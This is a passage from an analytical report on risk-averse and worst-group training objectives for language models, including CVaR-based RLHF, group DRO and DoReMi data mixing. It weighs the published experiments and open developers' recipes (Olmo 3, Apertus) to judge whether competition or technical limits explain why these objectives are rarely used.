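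A lower alpha made the drawback larger. The researchers varied the schedule and tested each version on 5,000 samples. The rewards are far above the hard-prompt score of −0.44, so they appear to be for all the prompts.

| Alpha | Warm-up (updates) | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.62 | 47.0 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Going from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the reward by 0.17 and the perplexity by 1.2. The next step, from 0.3 to 0.2, raised perplexity by another 1.1 but the reward by only 0.02. Shortening the warm-up also raised both reward and perplexity. Perplexity varied by about 0.9 between runs in the main experiment, so no single step is strong evidence, but perplexity rose each time the training became more risk-averse. The table does not show whether results in the tail kept improving after the overall reward levelled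 off. If they did, a developer might still accept the higher perplexity.

The supervised model that both methods started from had a perplexity of 39.6. Ordinary RLHF raised this by 4.7, to 44.3, and risk-averse RLHF raised it by 3.1 more, to 47.4. Developers use RLHF despite the first increase, so the smaller increase from risk aversion seems unlikely to deter them by itself.

### The average went up

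Tail-risk training raised the average score rather than lowering it in two experiments that report that score, each based on a single run.

| Experiment | Method | Average score | Score on hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | Untuned | 3.58 | 1.62 | 174.1 |
| GPT-2, web text | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, web text | Risk-Averse RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |
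| GPT-J, film reviews | Untuned | −0.06 | −2.67 | 21.6 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | Risk-Averse RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |

This apparent improvement without a tradeoff is slightly suspicious, because no tail-risk method can beat a true maximum of the average training reward. Ordinary RLHF had probably not reached that maximum. In the GPT-2 film review experiment, for instance, 194 batches of 128 amount to one pass through the training data. When training is short, extra practice on hard prompts may simply teach the task faster.

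The risk-averse model may also have moved further from its reference model. Both methods varied the KL penalty during training to keep the distance near a target, but Risk-Averse RLHF measured that distance only on the answers it had selected, so the overall distance may have been different. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the higher perplexity came from more aggressive adjustments to the model. A developer could do the same with ordinary RLHF by weakening the penalty or training for longer. The comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain if ordinary RLHF had reached the same perplexity.

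Liu and colleagues measured their models on the worst 80% of answers as well as the worst 20%, which gives another view of average performance. They reran Risk-Averse RLHF from its official code on Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, and averaged five runs. On the worst 80%, the more risk-averse model, trained at alpha = 0.1, scored 9.14 on a safety task, compared with 8.74 for the model trained at alpha = 0.9. It also did better on toxicity, scoring −0.086 against −0.094. It did worse only on film reviews, scoring 0.79 against 0.89, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

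Neither group found a clear loss on the score it trained for, but this does not show that the models lost no capability. The safety score measures only harmfulness, so a model could do well on it by refusing to answer or saying very little. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues also used a larger language model, Google's Gemma 4, as a second judge, but it too rated safety.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

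A developer may not have to choose one alpha for all its customers. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can set alpha to 0.1 for medical questions and 0.9 for casual conversation.

The model has five small sets of added parameters in its attention layers, and a tiny network uses alpha to determine how to mix them. During training, each prompt came with an alpha drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers then tested the model at values in between. On the safety task at alpha = 0.2, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that value. Training took about 8% longer than the rerun of Risk-Averse RLHF on Pythia-70M and about 25% longer on Pythia-2.8B.

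An adjustable level of risk aversion matters for the competition explanation because a company could set a high alpha for creative writing and a low one for hazardous uses. Even if risk aversion makes a model duller at creative writing, the company would then lose nothing there. On film reviews, for example, the adjustable model set to alpha = 0.8 scored 0.90 on the worst 80% of answers, while the model with a fixed alpha of 0.1 scored 0.79.

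The same feature could weaken the safety benefit, because a customer who finds the cautious setting annoying can ask for a looser one. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users in high-stakes fields to a tested range of settings. A company would also have to resist commercial pressure to widen that range.

### Results on larger models

If the technical explanation is right, gains in the tail should shrink as models grow. On film reviews, the gain over RLHF fell from 0.72 with GPT-2 to 0.40 with GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters. But too much else changed between the two experiments for the drop to be strong evidence about the effect of scale.

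Chaudhary and colleagues had a 24-hour limit on their server, so they trained GPT-J on only 70% of the data, and they ran each method once. They cut the batch from 128 prompts to eight, of which alpha = 0.4 would keep four, and trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They still ran out of memory and had to use a tuned GPT-2 as the reference model. The KL penalty therefore pulled GPT-J towards a much weaker model, with a perplexity of 39.6 on text where untuned GPT-J had 21.6. The method helped even under these conditions, which is somewhat encouraging, but with only one run per method, the improvement could be luck.

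Liu and colleagues report results for two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If these results are correct, the gains persist in both. On the safety task, training at alpha = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score for the worst 20% of answers by 2.91 points on all three models.

The results agree across models more closely than one would expect. The researchers trained Risk-Averse RLHF at five risk levels and tested each at four, which gives each model 20 scores per task. On the safety task, all 20 scores for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding scores for Pythia-70M. On film reviews they are all exactly 0.01 higher, and on toxicity exactly 0.005 higher. The Llama scores, which cover only the safety task, are all 0.06 or 0.07 higher than those for Pythia-2.8B.

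The scores of separately trained models do not normally differ by a constant, especially when the safety scores vary by about 0.2 from run to run. The untuned Pythia models' scores differ by the same constants, although one model has 40 times as many parameters as the other. Until someone explains this pattern, the results for the larger models add little independent evidence that the gains hold at larger scales. The Pythia-70M figures also warrant some caution because they are part of the same comparison.

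### Limiting harm without scoring everything together

The CVaR experiments used one score for everything, which makes it hard to see a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Chittepu and colleagues keep two separate scores, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost for harm. They build on Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness while capping the average cost. In place of that cap they compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model:

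$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_0^1\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Here Q(q) is the cost at rank q when outcomes are ranked across all prompts and answers, from 0 for the mildest to 1 for the most harmful. The method compares the two models' costs at each rank and adds up the improvements, which must total at least κ.

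The constraint is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which holds when the new model is at least as safe as the reference at every rank. It is weaker than dominance because the small plus sign turns every negative gap into zero. Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely costs, nine of 2 and one of 10, and the new model has nine of 1 and one of 20. Nine ranks improve by 1, for a probability-weighted total of 0.9. The worst cost doubles, but the plus sign sets that gap to zero. The new model would therefore satisfy a constraint with κ = 0.9, even though its average cost has risen from 2.8 to 2.9. It would violate a Safe RLHF constraint that capped average cost at the reference model's level.

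Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not by itself certify dominance. They also offer a version that weights some ranks more than others. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, the new model in the example would show no improvement and would fail. How well the method protects the tail therefore depends heavily on the weights a developer chooses.

In their experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and supervised tuning did. This held on both the test portion of BeaverTails, the safety data set used for training, and HarmBench, a separate set used to test whether safety carries over to unfamiliar requests. They describe the method's helpfulness as competitive with Safe RLHF's.

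This kind of comparison is the most relevant to the competition explanation because it measures helpfulness directly. If the helpfulness result is right, a developer that already uses Safe RLHF could switch to a tail-sensitive version with little loss of helpfulness. But "competitive" leaves room for a small loss, and the baseline, Safe RLHF, is itself a safety method. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much helpfulness a company that tunes for helpfulness alone would give up in total.

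### Whether the costs are large enough to matter

The table sets out the two experiments that trained on CVaR.

| Experiment | Largest model | Training runs | Capability cost found | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Three for the main GPT-2 results, one for GPT-J | Perplexity 4% to 7% higher than with RLHF, average score higher | Texas A&M University; the lead author has since moved to Amazon Web Services |
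| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 billion parameters | Five | Possibly a lower near-average score on film reviews, none on safety or toxicity | Tulane University |

The measured performance loss is too small to support the competition explanation. A company would have little reason to fear its rivals if its model became less toxic on hard prompts and had a higher average score, with a 7% increase in perplexity. If companies believed that these results carried over to their own models, commercial pressure would not explain well why they don't use the method.

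The experiments with conditional value at risk (CVaR) scored sentiment, toxicity and harmfulness, but buyers of language models care about coding, reasoning and following instructions. The experiments would not have detected a serious loss in coding ability, so they neither support nor refute the claim that commercial competition explains why tail-risk objectives are rare.

The harms were also mild and frequent. A training objective based on the worst 10% to 40% of answers is very different from one that targets a one-in-a-million disaster, and how much the latter would degrade the model is unknown. Perplexity rose with each step from 40% to 20%, so the increase at 1% could be much larger. The model wrote at most 48 tokens in the film task, and none of the CVaR tasks involved an agent that takes actions over many steps, where a single bad action may do more damage than any paragraph of text.

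Independent replication is only partial. Liu and colleagues are a separate group, but they used the original code and mainly compared Risk-Averse RLHF with untuned models and other risk-averse methods. So the evidence for the central claim, that it beats ordinary RLHF in the tail, still comes mostly from the group that invented it. Training at alpha = 0.9 approximates ordinary RLHF fairly well, and the comparison with alpha = 0.1 also supports the claim, subject to the doubts about those figures.

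Tail-weighted methods for reasoning, such as the bundling method RiskPO, raise capability if they work, and a company would adopt them for that reason alone. Their adoption would show that tail-weighted training can run in practice, but not that a company would give up anything for safety.

These groups work at universities, which fits both explanations. Companies may have left risk-averse fine-tuning to academics because it is not profitable, or because it does not yet work well enough to be worth their time.

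The experiments slightly favour the technical explanation, because the methods are unproven on the models and harms that matter, but they don't show that the methods fail. A more informative trial would tune the same chat model with each objective, keep the two resulting models equally far from the reference model, and measure severe failures alongside coding and general helpfulness. It would repeat this at several model sizes and risk levels. Such a trial would be well beyond the budget of a group that had to stop its GPT-J run after 24 hours.

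## Experiments with worst-group training and data mixtures

In pretraining, each group is usually a kind of text, such as court opinions or computer code, and a good worst-group model would predict every kind reasonably well. Researchers first used worst-group objectives to train robust models. They then used these objectives to choose training data for ordinary models, and reported large gains in average performance that later tests only partly confirmed.

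### From worst sentences to worst topics

A language model trained on mixed text fits the common kinds best. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured this with Yelp reviews in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding nine times as many news sentences to the training data raised this to 43, even though the number of review sentences stayed the same.

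Applying conditional value at risk (CVaR) to sentences means training on the fraction alpha that the model predicts worst. At alpha = 0.2, this gave a perplexity above 80 regardless of the share of news in the training data. The worst-predicted sentences can all be garbled text that resembles no real use of the model, and training then concentrates on them.

Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics and trained on the worst topics, a method they call topic CVaR. A topic's weight cannot exceed its share of the data divided by alpha. At alpha = 0.2, a topic that makes up a tenth of the text can get at most half of the weight. The method also compares the model's loss on each topic with the loss of a simple word-pair model fitted to the same topic. Without this correction, training focused almost entirely on text that is hard for any model, such as long news stories.

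When one training sentence in ten was from a review, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing half of the increase caused by the news data. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training data. When the training data contained only reviews, perplexity was about 2 points higher with a cautious alpha of 0.2 than with ordinary training.

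The method was unstable at small alpha. The researchers never trained below alpha = 0.2, even when reviews made up a smaller share of the data. They also gave every topic a minimum weight and smoothed the losses over time. So a form of CVaR worked for language modelling in 2019, but only with sensible groups, a baseline for difficulty and a fairly mild risk level.

### A measured trade between the average and the worst group

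Sagawa and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the possible downsides of worst-group training. Besides their photograph experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They divided the sentence pairs into six groups by the correct answer and by whether the second sentence contained a negation. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

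When BERT trained until it fitted nearly all its examples, group DRO did only slightly better on the worst group than ordinary training, with 66.4% accuracy against 65.7%. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group and ordinary training 66.0%. Average accuracy was 81.4% with group DRO and 82.8% without it, so a developer would give up 1.4 points of average accuracy to gain 11.7 points in the worst group.

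As with the celebrity photographs, group DRO needed regularisation to stop the model from fitting its training data perfectly. A strong penalty on large parameters worked well for the photographs but did not help BERT. Early stopping worked for both, although Zhai and colleagues raise doubts about it.

The competition explanation depends on trades like this one, with a visible loss in average performance and a larger gain in worst-group performance that most benchmarks would not measure. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a company would accept the trade, because they used a classifier and a group label for every training example. Chatbot developers have no such labels for most of the ways a chatbot can fail.

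### Choosing data with a worst-case objective

A pretraining data set mixes domains such as web pages, books and code, and the developer has to decide how much of each to include. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) at Stanford and Google DeepMind used group DRO to make this decision. Their main data set was the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains whose creators had chosen the default proportions by judgement.

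DoReMi starts with a small reference model, trained in the ordinary way. A second model of the same size, the proxy, then trains on the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\mathrm{ref})\big]$$

where L_i is the average loss per token in domain i and the weights w_i are non-negative and sum to 1. The difference in brackets is the excess loss, which shows how far the proxy lags behind the reference model. The average of the weights over the proxy's training becomes the data mixture for a large model, which trains in the ordinary way. The developer then has no further use for the proxy.

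Suppose the reference model has a loss of 2.0 on court opinions and 4.0 on old poetry, and the proxy has losses of 2.3 and 4.1. Poetry is harder, but the excess loss is 0.3 on the opinions and only 0.1 on the poetry, so the opinions gain weight. Each update multiplies a domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss and then rescales the weights. The opinions therefore gain about 22% relative to the poetry at every step while the gap lasts, and the weights can change substantially within a few steps.

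Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data for a model with 8 billion. The resulting mixture raised the share of Pile-CC, the Pile's main collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%. Across five tasks with one worked example per question, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 6.5 points higher than a model trained on the default mixture. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

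Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. Even with that added, matching the accuracy reached with the default mixture would take less than half the compute. A company could want this method without caring about worst cases. Xie and colleagues say they used DRO to train larger models more efficiently, whereas earlier work had used it to produce robust models.

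### What happened to the worst domain

The main results were averages, but Xie and colleagues also reported performance on the worst domain. The table gives log-perplexity (the average loss per token), so lower is better. The last column shows the number of domains on which a model beat the model of the same size trained on the default mixture.

| Model size | Training | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains improved |
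|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | n/a |
| 280 million | Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million | Ordinary, on DoReMi's mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | n/a |
| 1 billion | Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Ordinary, on DoReMi's mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 8 billion | Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | n/a |
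| 8 billion | Ordinary, on DoReMi's mixture from the 280-million proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |

At 8 billion parameters, the worst domain improved by 0.25 and the average by 0.24. The new mixture improved all domains by about the same amount, so the benefit was not specific to the worst one. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples and that very unpredictable text gains little from more. Moving data from both to the domains in between could then help all domains.

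The proxies matter more for the technical explanation because group DRO trained them directly. At 280 million parameters, the proxy beat the model trained on the default mixture on 19 domains. At 1 billion, it was worse on every domain, including the worst one. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but this is what we would expect if the technical explanation were right. The 1-billion-parameter proxy offered no trade-off between average and worst-domain performance, so even a developer with no rivals would have rejected it.

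Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy model did poorly because its training reweighted the loss instead of resampling the data. Training drew equal amounts from all 22 domains and multiplied each domain's loss by its weight. In a batch of 512 examples, a domain with 60% of the weight would supply about 23 examples, each counting about 13 times as much as it would under equal weights. Sampling in proportion to the weights would supply about 307 examples and make the gradient much less noisy. They suggest a version of group DRO that samples this way. If they are right, the failure at 1 billion parameters comes from a fault in one optimiser and can be fixed.

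### Equal sampling as the rival

The Pile's default proportions were a fairly weak baseline. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead compared several mixing methods with equal sampling, which draws the same amount from every group and needs no tuning. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of data. No existing method beat equal sampling on all six. The worst result came from DoReMi, with perplexity 6.9 points higher than equal sampling.

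The table shows DoReMi's results as differences from equal sampling, so negative numbers are improvements. DoReMi needs two extra training runs, one for the reference model and one for the proxy. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the two extra runs combined were limited to half the length of a full run.

| Groups in the data | Equal sampling, average perplexity | DoReMi, full tuning runs | DoReMi, short tuning runs |
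|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, StackExchange | 16.53 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 35.99 | +5.30 | +1.82 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.22 | −0.70 |
| Scientific papers, books, StackExchange | 35.11 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +6.90 | +1.16 |
| All seven groups | 26.43 | +0.70 | +2.34 |

DoReMi did better than equal sampling on three combinations and worse on three, and the shortfalls were much larger than the improvements. On the two combinations where it did worst, longer tuning made the result worse, so a lack of compute does not explain those failures. The three combinations where it did worse than equal sampling are the only ones that contain code from GitHub, though with only six combinations this could be a coincidence.

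Chen and colleagues trace the unreliability to a hidden assumption. They describe the effect of one round of training on group i as

$$L_i^{t+1}=L_i^{t}-b^t\sum_{j} A_{ij}^{t}\,p_j^{t}$$

where p_j is the share of group j in the data, b is a scaling factor and A_ij measures how much training on group j lowers the loss on group i. This equation fitted their training runs well when they estimated A from the runs. DoReMi in effect sets A_ij to zero whenever i and j differ, as if practice on web pages never helped with Wikipedia. Across methods and data sets, a less accurate A tended to go with worse results, although the correlation was moderate.

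There are good reasons not to treat this as a refutation of DoReMi. Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method, Aioli, which beat equal sampling on all six combinations by an average of 0.27 points. Their models also trained on far less data, about 82 million tokens each in the runs with two or three groups, compared with up to 105 billion for the large DoReMi model. Finally, Xie and colleagues had already found that DoReMi helped more on the Pile's 22 domains than on a dataset with eight, and Chen and colleagues used at most seven.

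On that eight-domain set, however, Xie and colleagues also used equal sampling as their baseline, and the first round of DoReMi only matched it. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, reached the accuracy of a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. So the two groups' results are compatible. DoReMi clearly improved on the Pile's default proportions, but its advantage over equal sampling is much less certain.

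### A larger comparison

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested DoReMi on larger models. It compared DoReMi with the team's own method, ByDoRe, and with three other methods, which predict the best mixture from small trial runs or from specialist models. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from 17 of the Pile's domains and averaged accuracy over 13 benchmarks. A second experiment used only GitHub code and emails from the energy company Enron.

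| Mixture | Accuracy, 17 domains (%) | Accuracy, code and emails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 45.75 | 37.72 |
| Pile-CC web pages only | 47.83 | n/a |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 |
| AutoScale | 46.15 | 35.45 |
| MDE | 45.47 | 35.72 |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 | 38.35 |

In the first experiment, DoReMi gained 2.19 points over the human mixture, but training on Pile-CC alone gained 2.08. Nearly all of the benefit may have come from using more web pages, a change that a developer could discover without a worst-case objective. The DoReMi weights (0.61 on Pile-CC and 0.07 on Wikipedia) match those Xie and colleagues published, so the experiment may have tested the published mixture rather than a new DoReMi run.

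DoReMi did better in the second experiment, scoring slightly above the human mixture. RegMix, AutoScale and MDE all fell below it because patterns from small runs did not carry over to the emails. A cautious developer might rank each method by the lower of its two scores, which would put DoReMi second, behind ByDoRe.

Yuan and colleagues also plot DoReMi's weights during training and find that they fluctuate widely. In pretraining the model usually sees each text once, so the loss on a domain depends heavily on which examples are in the batch. In their tests, sampling in proportion to the weights gave a lower loss than multiplying the losses by the weights, which supports Xie and colleagues' suspicion about the proxy.

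Their objection to the amount of computation DoReMi needs is less convincing. They put its search, with a 1-million-parameter proxy model, at 2.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the final model takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, so the search would add roughly 0.2%. Even the 8% that Xie and colleagues added would be worthwhile if the gains were dependable.

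Theory has so far offered little help with the instability. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most guarantees for DRO cover only convex problems. They prove that a single artificial neuron can be trained so that its error under the worst mixture of groups is within a constant factor of the best neuron's worst-group error. They also tried a related update, which penalises very unequal group weights, in further pretraining of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They describe these experiments as preliminary and measured average accuracy on 11 tasks.

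### What a fair test would measure

Average scores are a poor test of worst-group training, although they are a fair test of DoReMi as Xie and colleagues presented it, as a way to train better models with less compute. Suppose that equal sampling gives perplexities of 20 and 50 on two groups, and a robust method gives 32 and 46. The average perplexity rises from 35 to 39, so the robust method looks worse on average even though it improved the worse group by 4 points.

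This could in principle excuse some of DoReMi's failures, but probably not the largest ones. On GitHub and C4, average perplexity rose by 5.3 points, so the sum of the two perplexities rose by 10.6. If the harder group improved at all, the easier one must have worsened by more than 10.6 points, which few developers would accept in exchange.

A fair test would compare equal sampling, the mixture with the best average, DoReMi's mixture and a model trained directly with group DRO, all with the same total compute. It would report average and worst-group results for each. Excess loss over a common reference model would measure the worst group better than perplexity, which mainly identifies the text that is hardest to predict. The test would also need several runs at several model sizes, and a version of group DRO that samples by weight, because the existing version has a known fault.

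The results would depend as much on how the data is grouped as on the training method. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) regrouped training data by meaning instead of by source or task label, and this often lowered the loss even with equal sampling. The best number of groups differed widely between data sets. If groups are too broad, a good average can hide a failure on some of the examples. Group DRO may also put all its weight on a few strange examples if groups are too narrow, as CVaR did with sentences in 2019.

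None of these experiments grouped data by potential harm. A model that predicts patents and film subtitles equally well may still give dangerous medical advice. To use group DRO against severe harms, a developer would have to collect examples of each harm and label them as a group, and training would not directly protect against harms that nobody had listed.

### Why a company might try DoReMi and then drop it

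Google DeepMind's part in DoReMi shows that a large company will support research on a worst-case objective when it expects a better model for less compute. It doesn't show that the company used the method in a product. It also doesn't test the competition explanation, because DoReMi was expected to raise average performance, not sacrifice it for the worst case.

The later results give developers technical reasons to be wary of DoReMi. Its gain over equal sampling depended on the data, its domain weights were unstable, and a single large collection of web pages did almost as well in one comparison. A company that dropped it for these reasons would be making a sensible engineering decision, and would probably do the same without competitors.

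Direct commercial pressure cannot be the whole reason researchers judge these methods by average scores, because those who did so in 2025 and 2026 were mostly at universities with no model to sell. Researchers may still care about averages partly because commercial developers do.

No one has shown, in a large pretraining run, a tradeoff like the one Sagawa and colleagues found with BERT, where worst-group accuracy rose 11.7 points and average accuracy fell 1.4 points. If companies rejected such a tradeoff even though the gain was reliable, that would be evidence for the competition explanation, but the data-mixture experiments did not find one.

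## What developers without commercial stakes do

Two developers without commercial stakes have published enough detail to check their training, and neither uses a tail-risk objective in the stages after pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, makes the Olmo models. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS lead Apertus, which has had two generations so far. Both groups release their data and training code along with the weights. A developer that sells nothing cannot lose customers to a rival, so if competition were the only reason tail-risk objectives are rare, public and non-profit developers would be expected to use them.

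### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo team trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and finally on long documents in a shorter stage. The flagship version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

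The supervised tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter model contained about 2.27 million examples, of which about 90,000 (4%) concerned safety. Most of these came from collections of harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into answering them. The team made only two passes over the data to avoid overfitting, so weighting the worst examples more heavily might have had some effect despite the theorem of Zhai and colleagues.

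To choose the data, the team added one source at a time to a small basic mix and tested the resulting models. With safety examples added, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Mathematics barely changed (74.6 to 74.2), one coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7, and a chat score rose from 19 to 33. The final mix included safety data, but because none of the nine benchmarks measured harm, this kind of test would not show how that data affected safety.

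Olmo's preference tuning used 200,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair coming from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained Olmo to favour the better answer. The loss is an average over all pairs, and the worse answers reflect the smaller Qwen3 model's weak reasoning rather than Olmo's own worst outputs. This is therefore not training on the worst cases, even though every pair contains a bad answer.

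### What Olmo 3 maximises in reinforcement learning

The last stage uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes G answers to a prompt, a checker scores them, and training maximises

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big),\qquad A_i=R_i-\bar R$$

The sum runs over every token t of every answer i, and N is the total number of tokens in all G answers. R_i is the score of answer i, and A_i is how far that score lies above or below R̄, the group's average. The ratio ρ is the probability the current model gives a token divided by the probability before the update. ρ̄ is the same ratio clipped to a range that extends slightly further above 1 than below it. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio too far. The factor w corrects for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software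 that trains on them.

The fraction in front makes this an average over tokens, so an answer of 10,000 tokens has ten times the weight of an answer of 1,000 tokens with the same A_i. The severity of a mistake affects an answer's weight only through the score. For mathematics and instruction following, the score is 1 or 0. Coding answers get 1 or 0, or the share of tests passed, and another language model grades chat answers between 0 and 1.

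The objective in *Olmo 3* has no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* calls removing the penalty common practice and says that doing so "allows less-restricted policy updates" and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". The penalty normally guards against over-optimisation, and a checker that compares an answer with the correct one is harder to fool than a reward model. But the penalty also keeps a model close to the version already shaped by safety examples, and the team does not mention that function when explaining its choice.

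Standard GRPO also divides A_i by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The Olmo team left this division out because it inflates the influence of questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose the model gets one of eight answers right on a hard question and four of eight on a medium one. The sizes of the A_i add up to 1.75 for the hard question and 4 for the medium one, so the hard question has 44% as much influence. With the division, it would have 66%. Omitting the division removes this extra weight on questions the model usually fails, so the recipe is closer to a pure average than standard GRPO is.

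Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the team generated eight answers to each prompt and discarded prompts with a success rate above 62.5%. This resembles the first step of Chaudhary and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse RLHF. However, the team also halved the share of several mathematical tasks that were especially hard for the model, and discarded any group of answers that all had the same score, including groups that were all wrong. The recipe concentrates on questions of medium difficulty because these give the most information per answer.

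The team used about 105,000 prompts in this stage, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. It writes that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to compare every option, so it tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics. Those tests would have shown no benefit from a tail-risk objective that prevented harmful answers but left mathematics unchanged.

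### Quantile rewards in Apertus 1.0

The Apertus developers changed their pretraining objective to prevent one specific failure, the word-for-word recitation of training text. They used a variant of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model cannot learn a complete passage. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, report that it suppressed verbatim recall even of text the model had seen 128 times, while performance on other tasks held up. The loss is still an average over the remaining tokens, but the example suggests that a public developer will alter the objective of a run with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens if the method works and does little harm to performance.

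After supervised tuning, the team used quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). The name suggests a connection to CVaR, whose threshold is a quantile, but QRPO uses quantiles for a different purpose. It replaces the score r of an answer with its rank among the answers that a reference model would give to the same prompt:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

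Training then maximizes the average q minus a KL penalty. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever scale the reward model uses, which makes an otherwise intractable term in the training formula easy to calculate.

Suppose the reference model's ten equally likely answers to a prompt score −11, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their quantile rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Replacing the worst answer with the next worst gains 0.1, and so does replacing the second-best answer with the best. With the original scores, the first change would gain 12 points and the second 1. Quantile rewards therefore make training less sensitive to severe failures than averaging the original scores would, whereas CVaR at alpha = 0.1 would depend only on the −11.

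The team scored answers on ordinary topics with an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. For controversial topics, it had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven principles based on Swiss constitutional values. In a survey of Swiss residents, 91.3% said that a chatbot should always follow the principle on preventing harm, a higher share than for any other principle. But the language model gave a single rating for the whole charter, so clarity and courtesy could in theory offset some harm in an answer's rating.

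### Apertus 1.5 and the worst of twelve answers

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, whose models again have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their post-training added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 349,300 prompts covered mathematics, instruction following, code, reasoning puzzles, images, tables and a few law examinations. As in Olmo 3, safety was not one of the categories. A program rewarded a coding answer only if the answer passed every test.

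The next stage, preference tuning, includes the closest thing to a tail-risk method in any of these recipes. The 8-billion-parameter model generated twelve answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them. DPO then used the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one, so the model learned to avoid the bottom twelfth of its own answers to each prompt.

This differs from CVaR in two ways. The best answer matters as much as the worst, so a larger gap between them can come from either end. More importantly for safety, the judge scored only helpfulness, since ratings for truthfulness, honesty and instruction following had turned out to be highly correlated with it. A judge of helpfulness may rank a competent answer to a dangerous request well above a refusal. The prompts did include some about safety, and the overall safety score rose by 3.9 points for the small model and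 5.4 for the large one. Degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, fell from 1.7% to 0.6% and from 10.6% to 3.3%. (The large model had a round of ordinary DPO first, and then wrote eight answers per prompt.)

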